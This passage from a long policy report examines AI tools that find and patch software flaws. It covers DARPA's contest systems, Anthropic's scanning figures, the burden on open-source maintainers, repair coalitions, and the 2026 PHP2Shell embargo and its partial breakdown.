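DARPA also announced that the systems had found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The systems produced 11 patches for these, all for the Java programs. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers hired to check the findings reproduced 27.

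Not all of these were security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect errors of any kind when the library processes documents, so they do not treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Woeste suggests the systems should read a project's security rules before reporting anything.

The average patch took 45 minutes. DARPA's best-known figure, about $152 per successful task, is easy to misread because a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. It is also hard to reconcile with the teams' total spending of $359,000, which would cover about 2,360 successes at that rate. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted the duplicates.

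The cost per repaired flaw is more useful to a small defender. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on the final and got 19 patches accepted, or about $2,100 per patch. This excludes the cost of building the system, which later users do not have to pay.

### What happened to the tools

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams more than half a year after the contest, even though their code was public. The teams had designed them for a cloud setup that the organizers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines, and users had to rebuild the original environment to run it on new software. Buttercup was a partial exception, because Trail of Bits had also released a version that runs on a laptop with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

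Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, wrote OSS-CRS, a free framework, to solve this problem. It runs cyber reasoning systems on a single machine, limits how much each can spend on AI models, and lets them share findings. Moving each part of Atlantis into OSS-CRS took between one and a little over four days of one person's work.

The researchers then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, on one machine with 32 processor cores, for up to 24 hours per project. Each run had a $50 limit on AI model use. Atlantis found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe. If each project needed only one run, the models cost no more than $40 per flaw, not counting the machine or the time people spent reviewing the patches.

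The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, took in OSS-CRS in April 2026. It now also hosts FuzzingBrain, the system that finished fourth, and has a special interest group to develop these tools and help projects adopt them. DARPA had set aside $1.4 million in further prizes for finalists who used their systems on important real software, and had paid out $830,000 by the time the program ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

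| Who ran the tools | Flaws found | Projects | Fixed when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists, for DARPA's further prizes | 83 | More than 30 | Not given |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 9 |

FuzzingBrain reports that fewer than 5% of its findings were false alarms, which it attributes to checking every crash against four rules before telling anyone. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of its 62 findings. Some projects fixed their flaws within days, while BlueZ, which provides Bluetooth on Linux, had not yet fixed any of its five.

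In all three rows, the teams that built the tools also ran them. OpenSSF's two posts count the flaws those teams found, but not the maintainers who run the tools themselves. Maintainers have so far benefited mostly from checked reports, often with a proposed patch.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower still. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them to look for flaws. Some did not see how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success working with the US health department on flaws in medical devices.

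A town water utility has little direct use for such a tool because it buys its software and cannot change most of it, but it benefits when a supplier or maintainer uses one. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, expects fixes to common open-source components to reach even equipment makers that do not want to work with the teams.

### Free tools that run on paid models

The free systems do not come with a strong AI model. A Buttercup user needs an account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pays for what the agents use, but can set a spending limit. Team Atlanta was the only finalist to use a model it had trained further itself, and it too relied heavily on commercial ones. The contest gave defenders free knowledge of how to use these models well.

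That knowledge can save money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 having Claude search a large program and learn little of value. Brunson's company makes a competing tool, so his estimate may be pessimistic. Some of the contest's systems can also limit such bills. Buttercup calls AI models only where conventional tools fall short. RoboDuck relies on models much more, but a cheap first round of scoring reduces the number of expensive checks. In the final, the teams spent $359,000, of which $82,000 went to AI models.

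The models have improved greatly since then. The teams mostly used ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On CyberGym, the share of known vulnerabilities that AI models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A system designed in 2025 may therefore add less to a current model than it did to an older one, although it still controls costs and tests patches.

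Free tools can also use these newer models. Users of OSS-CRS can switch to another model, including an open-weight model on their own computers, by editing a settings file. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight models match the cyber skills of closed models from the spring of 2026, which are much newer than those in the contest. A defender who does not want to depend on a leader could therefore probably run the winning design with a stronger model than the winners had. We can learn little from the contest about how well this works, because the teams hardly explored open models. CRSBench, which OpenSSF (2026) presented, is a set of tests that draws on the contest's problems and could be used to measure this.

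A defender with free tools and an open-weight model would still trail the leader. Suppose a program has ten flaws, of which any tool can find five, a half-year-old open-weight model can find three more, and only the newest models can find the other two. The defender can find and fix eight. Criminals who use the same kind of model then find nothing, but the leader can still find two. Free tools thus protect better against the many ordinary attackers than against the strongest one.

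Companies with the best models now also offer free searches for flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic announced its OSS Scanner, which uses the company's strongest models to scan open-source projects that sign up. The scanner sends the projects reports that no person has reviewed, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that checked findings before reporting them. It reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

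A maintainer with no money and little time may find such a service easier than running OSS-CRS. But both services cover open-source projects, so a small bank with private code would still need a tool it can run itself.

### Do attackers gain as much?

Anyone can download these tools, including criminals. Nick Reese, a former emerging technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools could give attackers an advantage too. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits argued in DARPA's podcast that defenders need scale because they have to defend everywhere, while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that AI finally gives them that scale.

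Part of each system is useful only to defenders. An attacker has no reason to write a patch or check that the program still works, and these steps account for much of the engineering. An input that crashes a program is also not yet a working exploit, because making a program fail is usually easier than taking control of it. But the attacker can stop once it has a usable flaw, while the defender still has to patch it, which is where the systems make the most mistakes.

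Access to source code favors defenders more clearly. The contest's systems need the code and a way to build it, so a company can run them on its private software, but an outsider with only the finished program cannot do so directly. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to analyze the finished software inside medical devices. Open-source projects lack this protection because attackers can read their code as easily as maintainers can.

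Keeping the systems secret would probably not have stopped capable attackers for long. AI wrote more than 90% of the code for FuzzingBrain, which a university team took to fourth place. A criminal group with some skill and an account with an AI company could build something similar. Secrecy would have hurt small projects more, because they are less able to build such a system themselves.

Timing matters most for open-source software. If both sides run the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts, provided that they search first and install the fixes. If no defender has searched a project, only the attacker learns of the flaws the tool finds there. The finalists' later searches found flaws in probably fewer than 100 projects, while more than 1,000 are available in OSS-Fuzz's format alone. The finalists may have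 searched others and found nothing, but most projects probably haven't been searched yet.

Searching the rest would be cheap. At the $50 limit that Chin and colleagues used, one run on each of 1,000 projects would cost at most $50,000 for the AI models, plus the cost of computers. An attacker could afford that as easily as a coalition of defenders could. At the rate of ten flaws in eight projects, the runs would find about 1,250 new flaws, though the sample is too small to be sure that rate would hold. The defenders would have to check and repair all of the flaws, while the attacker would need only a few.

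## Who repairs the flaws that AI finds?

Maintainers do most of the checking and repairing of open-source software, and there are few of them. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reported in October that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid people. *Handling Your First GHSA*, from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, describes the people who check reports and write fixes as mostly unpaid volunteers.

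Firms get far more out of open-source software than they put in. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, but that having every firm write its own copy would cost $8.8 trillion. They also found that 5% of developers had created 96% of the software's value to firms. A 2024 survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers put firms' contributions at about $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' working time. But employees tend to work on what their employer needs, so much of this effort probably never reaches small, widely used libraries that get little attention.

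AI shifts the funding gap from finding flaws to repairing them. In the example of the library with a thousand users, no firm would pay $60,000 alone to search for flaws, but any of them would pay $50 if AI cut the price that far. Repair still takes the maintainers' time, and the firms have no more reason to pay for that than before. All thousand may also run the same search and send their findings to the same two volunteers.

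### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Project Glasswing provides the best figures on what happens between finding a flaw and fixing it. Anthropic gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on May 22.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 |
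| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those checked, real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. Somebody then had to look for an existing fix and write a report. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked at the maintainers' request, so only the model had judged their severity. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be serious. This assumes that the unchecked findings are serious as often as the checked ones, and it will be too high if the firms started with the most convincing findings.

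Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. First, its policy normally allows 90 days before publication, and most of the reports were recent. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for these patches and probably missed some. Third, maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

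Later figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, which counts flaws of every severity, make it possible to test the first reason. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces the first totals. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard's totals on November 2.

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
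| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share patched doubled, so maintainers had partly just needed more time. But by November, they had had the first 1,596 reports for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, maintainers would have patched fewer than 40% of them. The number of reported flaws without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average rate since May of just over three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all.

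Anthropic's count of patched flaws probably also leaves out some fixes, because it includes a patch only if it appears after the report. VulnCheck, a security company, found several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports by November, so they are not ignoring most of them. Some probably replied that they do not plan a fix, because a real flaw can be in code that attackers cannot normally reach.

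Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and 94.2% of those were real. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so those maintainers have to check the flaws as well as repair them.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they are faster because a company can change its own code at once, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers and a disclosure process. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic sells the tool and did not say how many companies used it or how serious the flaws were.

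Mozilla is a better test, because the source code of its Firefox browser is public but its developers are paid. It fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. This suggests that having paid staff who know the code matters more than whether the code is open. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects depend heavily on volunteers, now at least searches for flaws itself. In August its teams scanned 230 code repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026).

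### What a report costs the people who receive it

curl, a tool for transferring data, has billions of installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the flood of reports in most detail. The project used to pay people who reported flaws. In 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports that described functions and crashes that did not exist, and early in 2026 it stopped paying. It also left HackerOne, a service for handling such reports, but returned a month later because email and GitHub had worked less well, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). It did not bring back the payments.

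The reports then improved, but their number did not fall. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimated that each one takes hours to days of work. Better reports take longer because curl's maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. Many correctly describe a bug but are wrong about whether an attacker could use it. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix, but the reports seldom include a fix. Stenberg saw no similar rise in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes, so the people running these tools are mostly reporting problems and leaving the repairs to the maintainers.

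Other projects have seen similar growth. The team behind OpenSSL, software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, said in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick estimated that just reading and understanding a report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 70 messages would take 35 to 70 hours a month. If each took a full day, as some of curl's do, they would occupy more than three people full time.

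The person who runs the scan pays almost none of the cost of reviewing and fixing what it finds. Stenberg quotes an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security tools, for scanning a company program of 1.8 million lines. The AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting repairs.

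In March, low-quality reports were still going mainly to the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with them. Maintainers of smaller projects told Axios that they feared being next (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). By November, Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects. Across all software, the main public catalog of vulnerabilities had added 88,601 entries by October 29, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. Better detection is probably not the only cause. But Epoch AI also saw a spike in severe flaws reported by 21 established organizations, a sample chosen to exclude poor submissions, and thought that easier discovery almost certainly explained some of it.

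### Why duplicates pile up

In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that duplicate reports had made the private security mailing list for the kernel, the core of the operating system, "almost entirely unmanageable". Several people would run the same AI tool, find the same flaw and each send in a report.

When more people run the same model on a program, they soon find almost nothing new. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, a model can find 20 of them, and each run has an even chance of finding any one of the 20. The first person to run it finds ten flaws on average. The second also finds ten, but only five are new. After ten people have run it, they have sent about 100 reports covering almost all of the 20 flaws, and the tenth person has added about one-fiftieth of a flaw on average. The maintainers still have to read the 80 duplicate reports to learn that they are duplicates, which takes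 40 hours at half an hour each. The 30 flaws that the model cannot find remain. Someone with a different tool that could find ten of those, again with an even chance for each, would find five on average in the first run.

Anthropic has also reported duplicates of its own findings and of another finder's. Its total of reported flaws fell between its October and November updates, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the findings had duplicated earlier ones. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic reported well after AISLE, another AI-based finder, had found it and supplied a fix.

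Duplicate reports can help maintainers decide which flaws to fix first. If five researchers using the same model find the same flaw in a week, an attacker with that model will probably find it too, and keeping the flaw secret gives less protection than it used to. According to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the kernel's developers responded by moving reports to a public channel, where finders can see what others have already sent. This saves reading time but also shows attackers flaws that have no fix yet, so it works much better for flaws that any attacker could find with a common tool than for rare ones.

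### The repair coalitions

Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five initiatives to handle the reports, and the US government added its own.

| Initiative | Who pays | What it promised | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM, its subsidiary Red Hat and their customers | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | More than 400 flaws fixed by early October |
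| Athena | Chainguard and about two dozen other companies | One place to merge duplicate reports and send maintainers patches in batches | More than 2,000 patches written by late June |
| Akrites | Companies, through the Linux Foundation | A shared response team and a standard disclosure process | No repair figures |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | Financial firms, through a Linux Foundation forum | Faster repair of the open-source software they use | No repair figures |
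| Gold Eagle | US taxpayers | Receiving and patching flaws at unprecedented speed | A system for sorting reports |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub | Checked reports with suggested fixes | 99 reports, 55 flaws fixed by mid-November |

NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance is the fifth industry initiative.

Lightwell has the most money and the clearest business model. Banks and card companies, including JPMorganChase, Citi and Visa, were early adopters. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, describes how customers report a flaw in the old version of a program they still run, and Red Hat repairs that version and sends it to them. Customers pay for the repaired old version, but Red Hat also works with the program's maintainers on the fix, so other users may benefit. Lightwell produced the 400 fixes, all in widely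 used Java libraries, in about four months. That is one fix for every 50 engineers promised, so most of those engineers have presumably not started or are doing other work.

Athena reported faster progress, processing more than 20,000 findings and writing 2,000 patches for 500 projects within weeks of its launch, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). That total cannot be compared with Anthropic's 629, which counts only patches that projects adopted. Athena also plans to build hardened versions of affected software before it makes the flaws public. If members get those versions first, they have a private reason to join. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, said banks had approached the company because frontier models had helped them find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

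Gold Eagle's scope has shrunk since its launch. In July the White House promised to patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", using the government's existing resources. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the program could coordinate repairs but not order them, and that the administration had not named the agency that would run it. By August it was an addition to the reporting platform of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It collects reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates, and CISA presents it as a supplement to private work (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought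 the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. In September CISA said it was moving to a more automated platform.

Removing duplicate reports is useful only if they arrive in one place. Gold Eagle, Athena and Lightwell all call themselves clearinghouses, so if three finders each report the same flaw to a different one, the maintainer can still get three reports.

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran described produced only 99 reports, but its results are the most useful. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers reproduced each remaining flaw by hand and drafted a fix. They spent about two days on each project. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, though only 14 of the fixes had reached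 a released version.

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports similar success by the same Microsoft laboratory with the Linux kernel, where 59 reports led to 38 accepted fixes. The pilot's rate of 56% and the kernel's 64% are about five times the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. The number of reports per project does not explain the gap, because the pilot sent its six projects an average of 16 each and Anthropic sent its 680 projects between seven and eight. Careful checking, suggested fixes and the choice of projects probably explain part of it. The six pilot projects had all received money from a GitHub security fund, and companies employ many of the kernel's developers, while Anthropic's reports went to hundreds of projects without those advantages.

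Checking reports this carefully would not be expensive. If all seven researchers worked full time for the two days, each project took 14 person-days. Doing the same for 1,000 projects would take about 64 person-years, or roughly $13 million at $200,000 per person-year. That covers only the work before a report goes out, and the maintainers would still have to review and release every fix.

### Public or corporate money

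Corporate money is arriving faster and in larger amounts than public money. It follows corporate needs, as the joint-product model of alliances predicts. Banks will pay Red Hat to repair the old Java libraries they run, because they get the repaired version. They have much less reason to pay for a maintainer's time on a library they share with a million others. Some corporate support is tied to the donor's products. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million for its Secure Open Source Fund, part of it in credits for Microsoft's cloud.

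The fund also pays for training and expertise, which may help maintainers more than another scanner would. Its backers include American Express, Datadog, Shopify and Stripe, which are in different businesses but all depend on open-source code. Still, the fund's fourth session included 50 projects, while Anthropic's reports went to 680.

Governments can pay for work that no customer will buy. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which contracts maintainers to improve and secure their software, had spent more than €23 million on about 60 projects by 2025. GitHub commissioned a study of how to extend such programs across Europe. GitHub would benefit because the money would support projects it hosts, but its argument that governments fund roads and bridges better than shared software does not depend on that interest.

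Governments can withdraw public money, as happened to MS-ISAC in 2025. Public money can also displace private money, as one member's purchases displaced another's in the four-member alliance. A government would achieve nothing by paying for repairs that IBM would have made anyway, so it would do better to start with libraries that have many users but no large customer willing to pay.

Paying one full-time maintainer $150,000 a year for each of the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard would cost about $100 million a year, a fiftieth of what IBM and Red Hat have promised for Lightwell. Hiring these maintainers would be harder than funding them. Someone new to a project may need months to learn its code well enough to judge a patch, and some volunteers who already know the code have other jobs they do not want to leave.

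## Do shared fixes protect the slowest members?

Paying for repairs doesn't ensure that every member benefits, because a published patch also helps attackers find the flaw in the software of members who haven't installed it yet. Keeping the flaw secret forever would leave every member without a patch if someone else found it.

### How fast patches and exploits arrive

Organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already using, according to research by the credit rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch to first exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before AI models could write useful exploits.

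AI has since made this work easier, as GLM-5.3's results with the Firefox fixes showed. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate by Joviane Jardim of the Swedish security company Detectify that most attackers can now build a working exploit in under an hour. Exploits for the flaws Jardim was discussing took longer.

Faster exploits do the most additional harm to members who used to patch in time. Suppose half of a coalition's careful members install a patch within three days, half of the rest within the next three, and so on. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, only about one careful member in a thousand is still exposed when it is ready. If they need one day, 79% are still exposed. If slow members follow the same pattern with 90 days in place of three, their exposed share rises only from 79% to 99%.

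A coalition can respond by getting its members to patch faster, or by protecting as many of them as possible before it publishes the patch. Coordinated disclosure takes the second approach, using a private period called an embargo. In 2026, the maintainers of PHP used an embargo to protect much of the web.

### Two old flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use it, including those built with WordPress and Drupal (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*).

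The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the case to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems the audit found, a developer noticed the first signs of a deeper one. The developers suspected an attacker might be able to exploit it, but they found no way to do so, and other problems seemed more urgent.

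They drafted several repairs anyway. Each one risked breaking existing websites, gave attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources. The team has started to allow majority decisions.

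AI helped show how dangerous the problem was. On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, OpenAI's program for open-source security. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported that attackers could use the 2024 problem to run their own code on a server. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that never succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. On August 24, the cloud security company Wiz reported another way to exploit the problem.

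Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quotes Wiz's explanation that an exploit needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that frontier models had made this much easier. Three teams reported the problem within two weeks, so an attacker with a similar model might have found it too. Calif and OpenAI were part of the same program, so Wiz's report is better evidence of that possibility.

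The repair then became the foundation's top security priority. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, and the staff worked through weekends. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that it led the coalition of researchers and security providers while PHP's maintainers led the fixes. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the plan was to get the fixes to the companies that run the most servers before the public release.

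### The last four days

The embargo on the pair of flaws, which the researchers named PHP2Shell, broke down just before the end. The times in the table come from the PHP Foundation, Krebs, Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon detects an attempt to exploit the flaws |
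| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalog numbers start circulating online |
| October 20, 21:57 | Decoy servers run by the security company OffSeq receive their first request resembling an attack |
| October 21, 03:02 | Cloudflare turns on protective rules for its customers |
| October 21, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

A post on the forum Hacker News leaked the catalog numbers, the range of affected versions and the kind of damage an attacker could do, but not where the flaws were. The foundation says this happened two days before the planned release, so the project brought the release forward by a day. After the leak, PHP's maintainers announced when the patches would arrive and said they might publish them sooner if details got out or attacks began.

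Governments passed on the warning overnight. The EU's computer emergency team advised organizations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their websites from the internet. Hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution, including government sites in Europe and elsewhere, and Nintendo shut down some services. The owners accepted a definite loss of service to avoid a possible break-in, which is easier for an agency that publishes information than for a shop that takes orders.

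Cloudflare's network sits between visitors and its customers' websites, so the company can block a suspicious request before it reaches the site. Cloudflare (2026) says it had blocking rules in place before the public disclosure and turned them on by default. It acted about 11 hours before the patches came out. Fastly, a competitor, also announced protection for its customers.

Krazit (2026) wrote in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process was in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but that it broke down "at the moment of truth". That describes the leak fairly, but it describes the outcome less fairly.

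### Why the mass break-ins did not come

Attack attempts had reached the millions by the day after the release, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. On October 26, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a Dutch laboratory's decoy servers had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. But Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said there was still no reliable way to break into servers indiscriminately.

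Some attacks still succeeded. A researcher's decoy servers recorded 35 successful break-ins, although he had made them easy to attack. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, taken over 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. The coalition thus largely averted a mass compromise but did not stop a small number of targeted attacks.

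It helped that few organizations knew the details for most of the ten weeks and that PHP's maintainers controlled the repair. Cloudflare could also protect many sites with one change, including those whose owners were asleep or had never heard of the flaws. This turned part of a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one, as Microsoft's remote switch had done in Ukraine. The patches were also free, so nobody had to negotiate a price before installing them.

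*Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* (Molteni, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how WordPress's security team privately warned Cloudflare of two flaws in July. Cloudflare protected both free and paid customers with firewall rules, but told them that the rules were "not a substitute for patching". Such rules recognize suspicious requests but leave the flaw in place, so an attacker may find a request that they miss. On October 27, Cloudflare invited outside researchers to try to get past its PHP rules.

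Luck also played a large part. Whittaker credits the embargo but also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit, and this difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. About half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive the official fix, according to Jardim. Many of them were probably not behind Cloudflare or a similar service, yet attackers did not take those over in large numbers. The embargo probably helped by giving attackers ten fewer weeks to work out an exploit. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, the same coalition might have protected Cloudflare's customers while attackers took over much of the rest of the web.

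### Who was left exposed

PHP's maintainers issued patches for versions 8.2 and newer. If Jardim's estimate is right, roughly a third of all websites could not get the official fix without first moving to a newer version, which can break a site's other code. OffSeq lists adapted fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but only as source code that somebody has to build and install. An owner who has not updated a site in years is unlikely to do that. Arghire (2026) also noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions.

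Some owners don't know they run PHP. Jardim's examples were an old marketing site, a control panel at a hosting company and a device with PHP built in. A free patch and a clear warning from a coalition won't help these owners until someone lists what they own. Device owners usually also have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

Even owners who made a special effort to patch on the first day in October had to do it again in November. Somebody published another serious PHP flaw two days after the October patches, and the fix was not due until November 19, almost four weeks later (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On that day PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Slow members are more likely to miss the second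 update than the first, because the second gets less publicity.

### Do embargoes still work?

Anil Madhavapeddy argues that shared fixes are becoming less effective for open-source software because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the maintainers announce it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes his argument and his conclusion that projects must patch and release faster.

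Developers of an open-source project usually add a repair to the main copy of the code first and copy it into the released versions later. Some never copy it, which leaves their users vulnerable while anyone can read the repair. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that an automated search had turned up thousands of such cases. The most serious were easy to spot because the developers had labeled the change with the number of a security advisory. Orca sells security products, and some of the cases may be harmless. But an attacker could run the same search, and it doesn't require a frontier model.

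The PHP case supports both sides of the dispute. PHP's embargo lasted ten weeks before the leak, and the leaked post contained no technical details. Five days after the maintainers published the repaired code, watchTowr still saw no reliable mass exploit, even though the whole industry was using AI to look for one. If a published patch was not enough for most attackers, a few clues would hardly have been enough. But the security company Trail of Bits said it had built, but not published, an exploit that worked against ordinary server setups, so a capable team could build one within days.

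The attempt Amazon detected on October 17 is harder to explain, because it came three days before the leak. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The two possibilities have different consequences for how long an embargo should last and how many organizations should know.

Suppose each organization that knows the secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any given week. If ten organizations know it for ten weeks, it stays safe 61% of the time. If a hundred know it for all ten weeks, it stays safe less than 1% of the time. If ten know it for nine weeks and the other ninety learn it only in the tenth, it stays safe 39% of the time. Telling the other ninety late therefore protects the secret much better than telling everyone at the start.

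Discretion does not stop outsiders from finding the flaw on their own. If the chance of that is 5% a week, the ten-week embargo's chance of surviving falls from 39% to 23%. If AI raises the weekly chance of discovery to 20%, the embargo's chance of surviving falls to 4%. At that higher rate, a two-week embargo with ten organizations in the first week and a hundred in the second would survive 37% of the time. Nobody knows the real rates, but three teams reported the PHP problem within two weeks, which suggests that the chance of independent discovery can be high once researchers point a capable model at the right part of a program.

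Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a plan OpenAI has proposed based on the PHP response. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a repair, partly by having frontier models look for ways around it. Organizations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, hear next, followed by governments and then a wider group of operators. After the release, the coalition helps users install the patch. The maintainers decide who learns what and reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it or the repair stalls. OpenAI asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates, so its plan leaves the main questions in the dispute open.

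### What faster release would cost

A shorter embargo leaves developers less time to get the fix right. PHP's developers had ten weeks and help from several companies, yet one of their fixes was incomplete. When a hurried patch breaks websites, owners also learn to wait before installing the next one, so the slowest members take even longer to patch.

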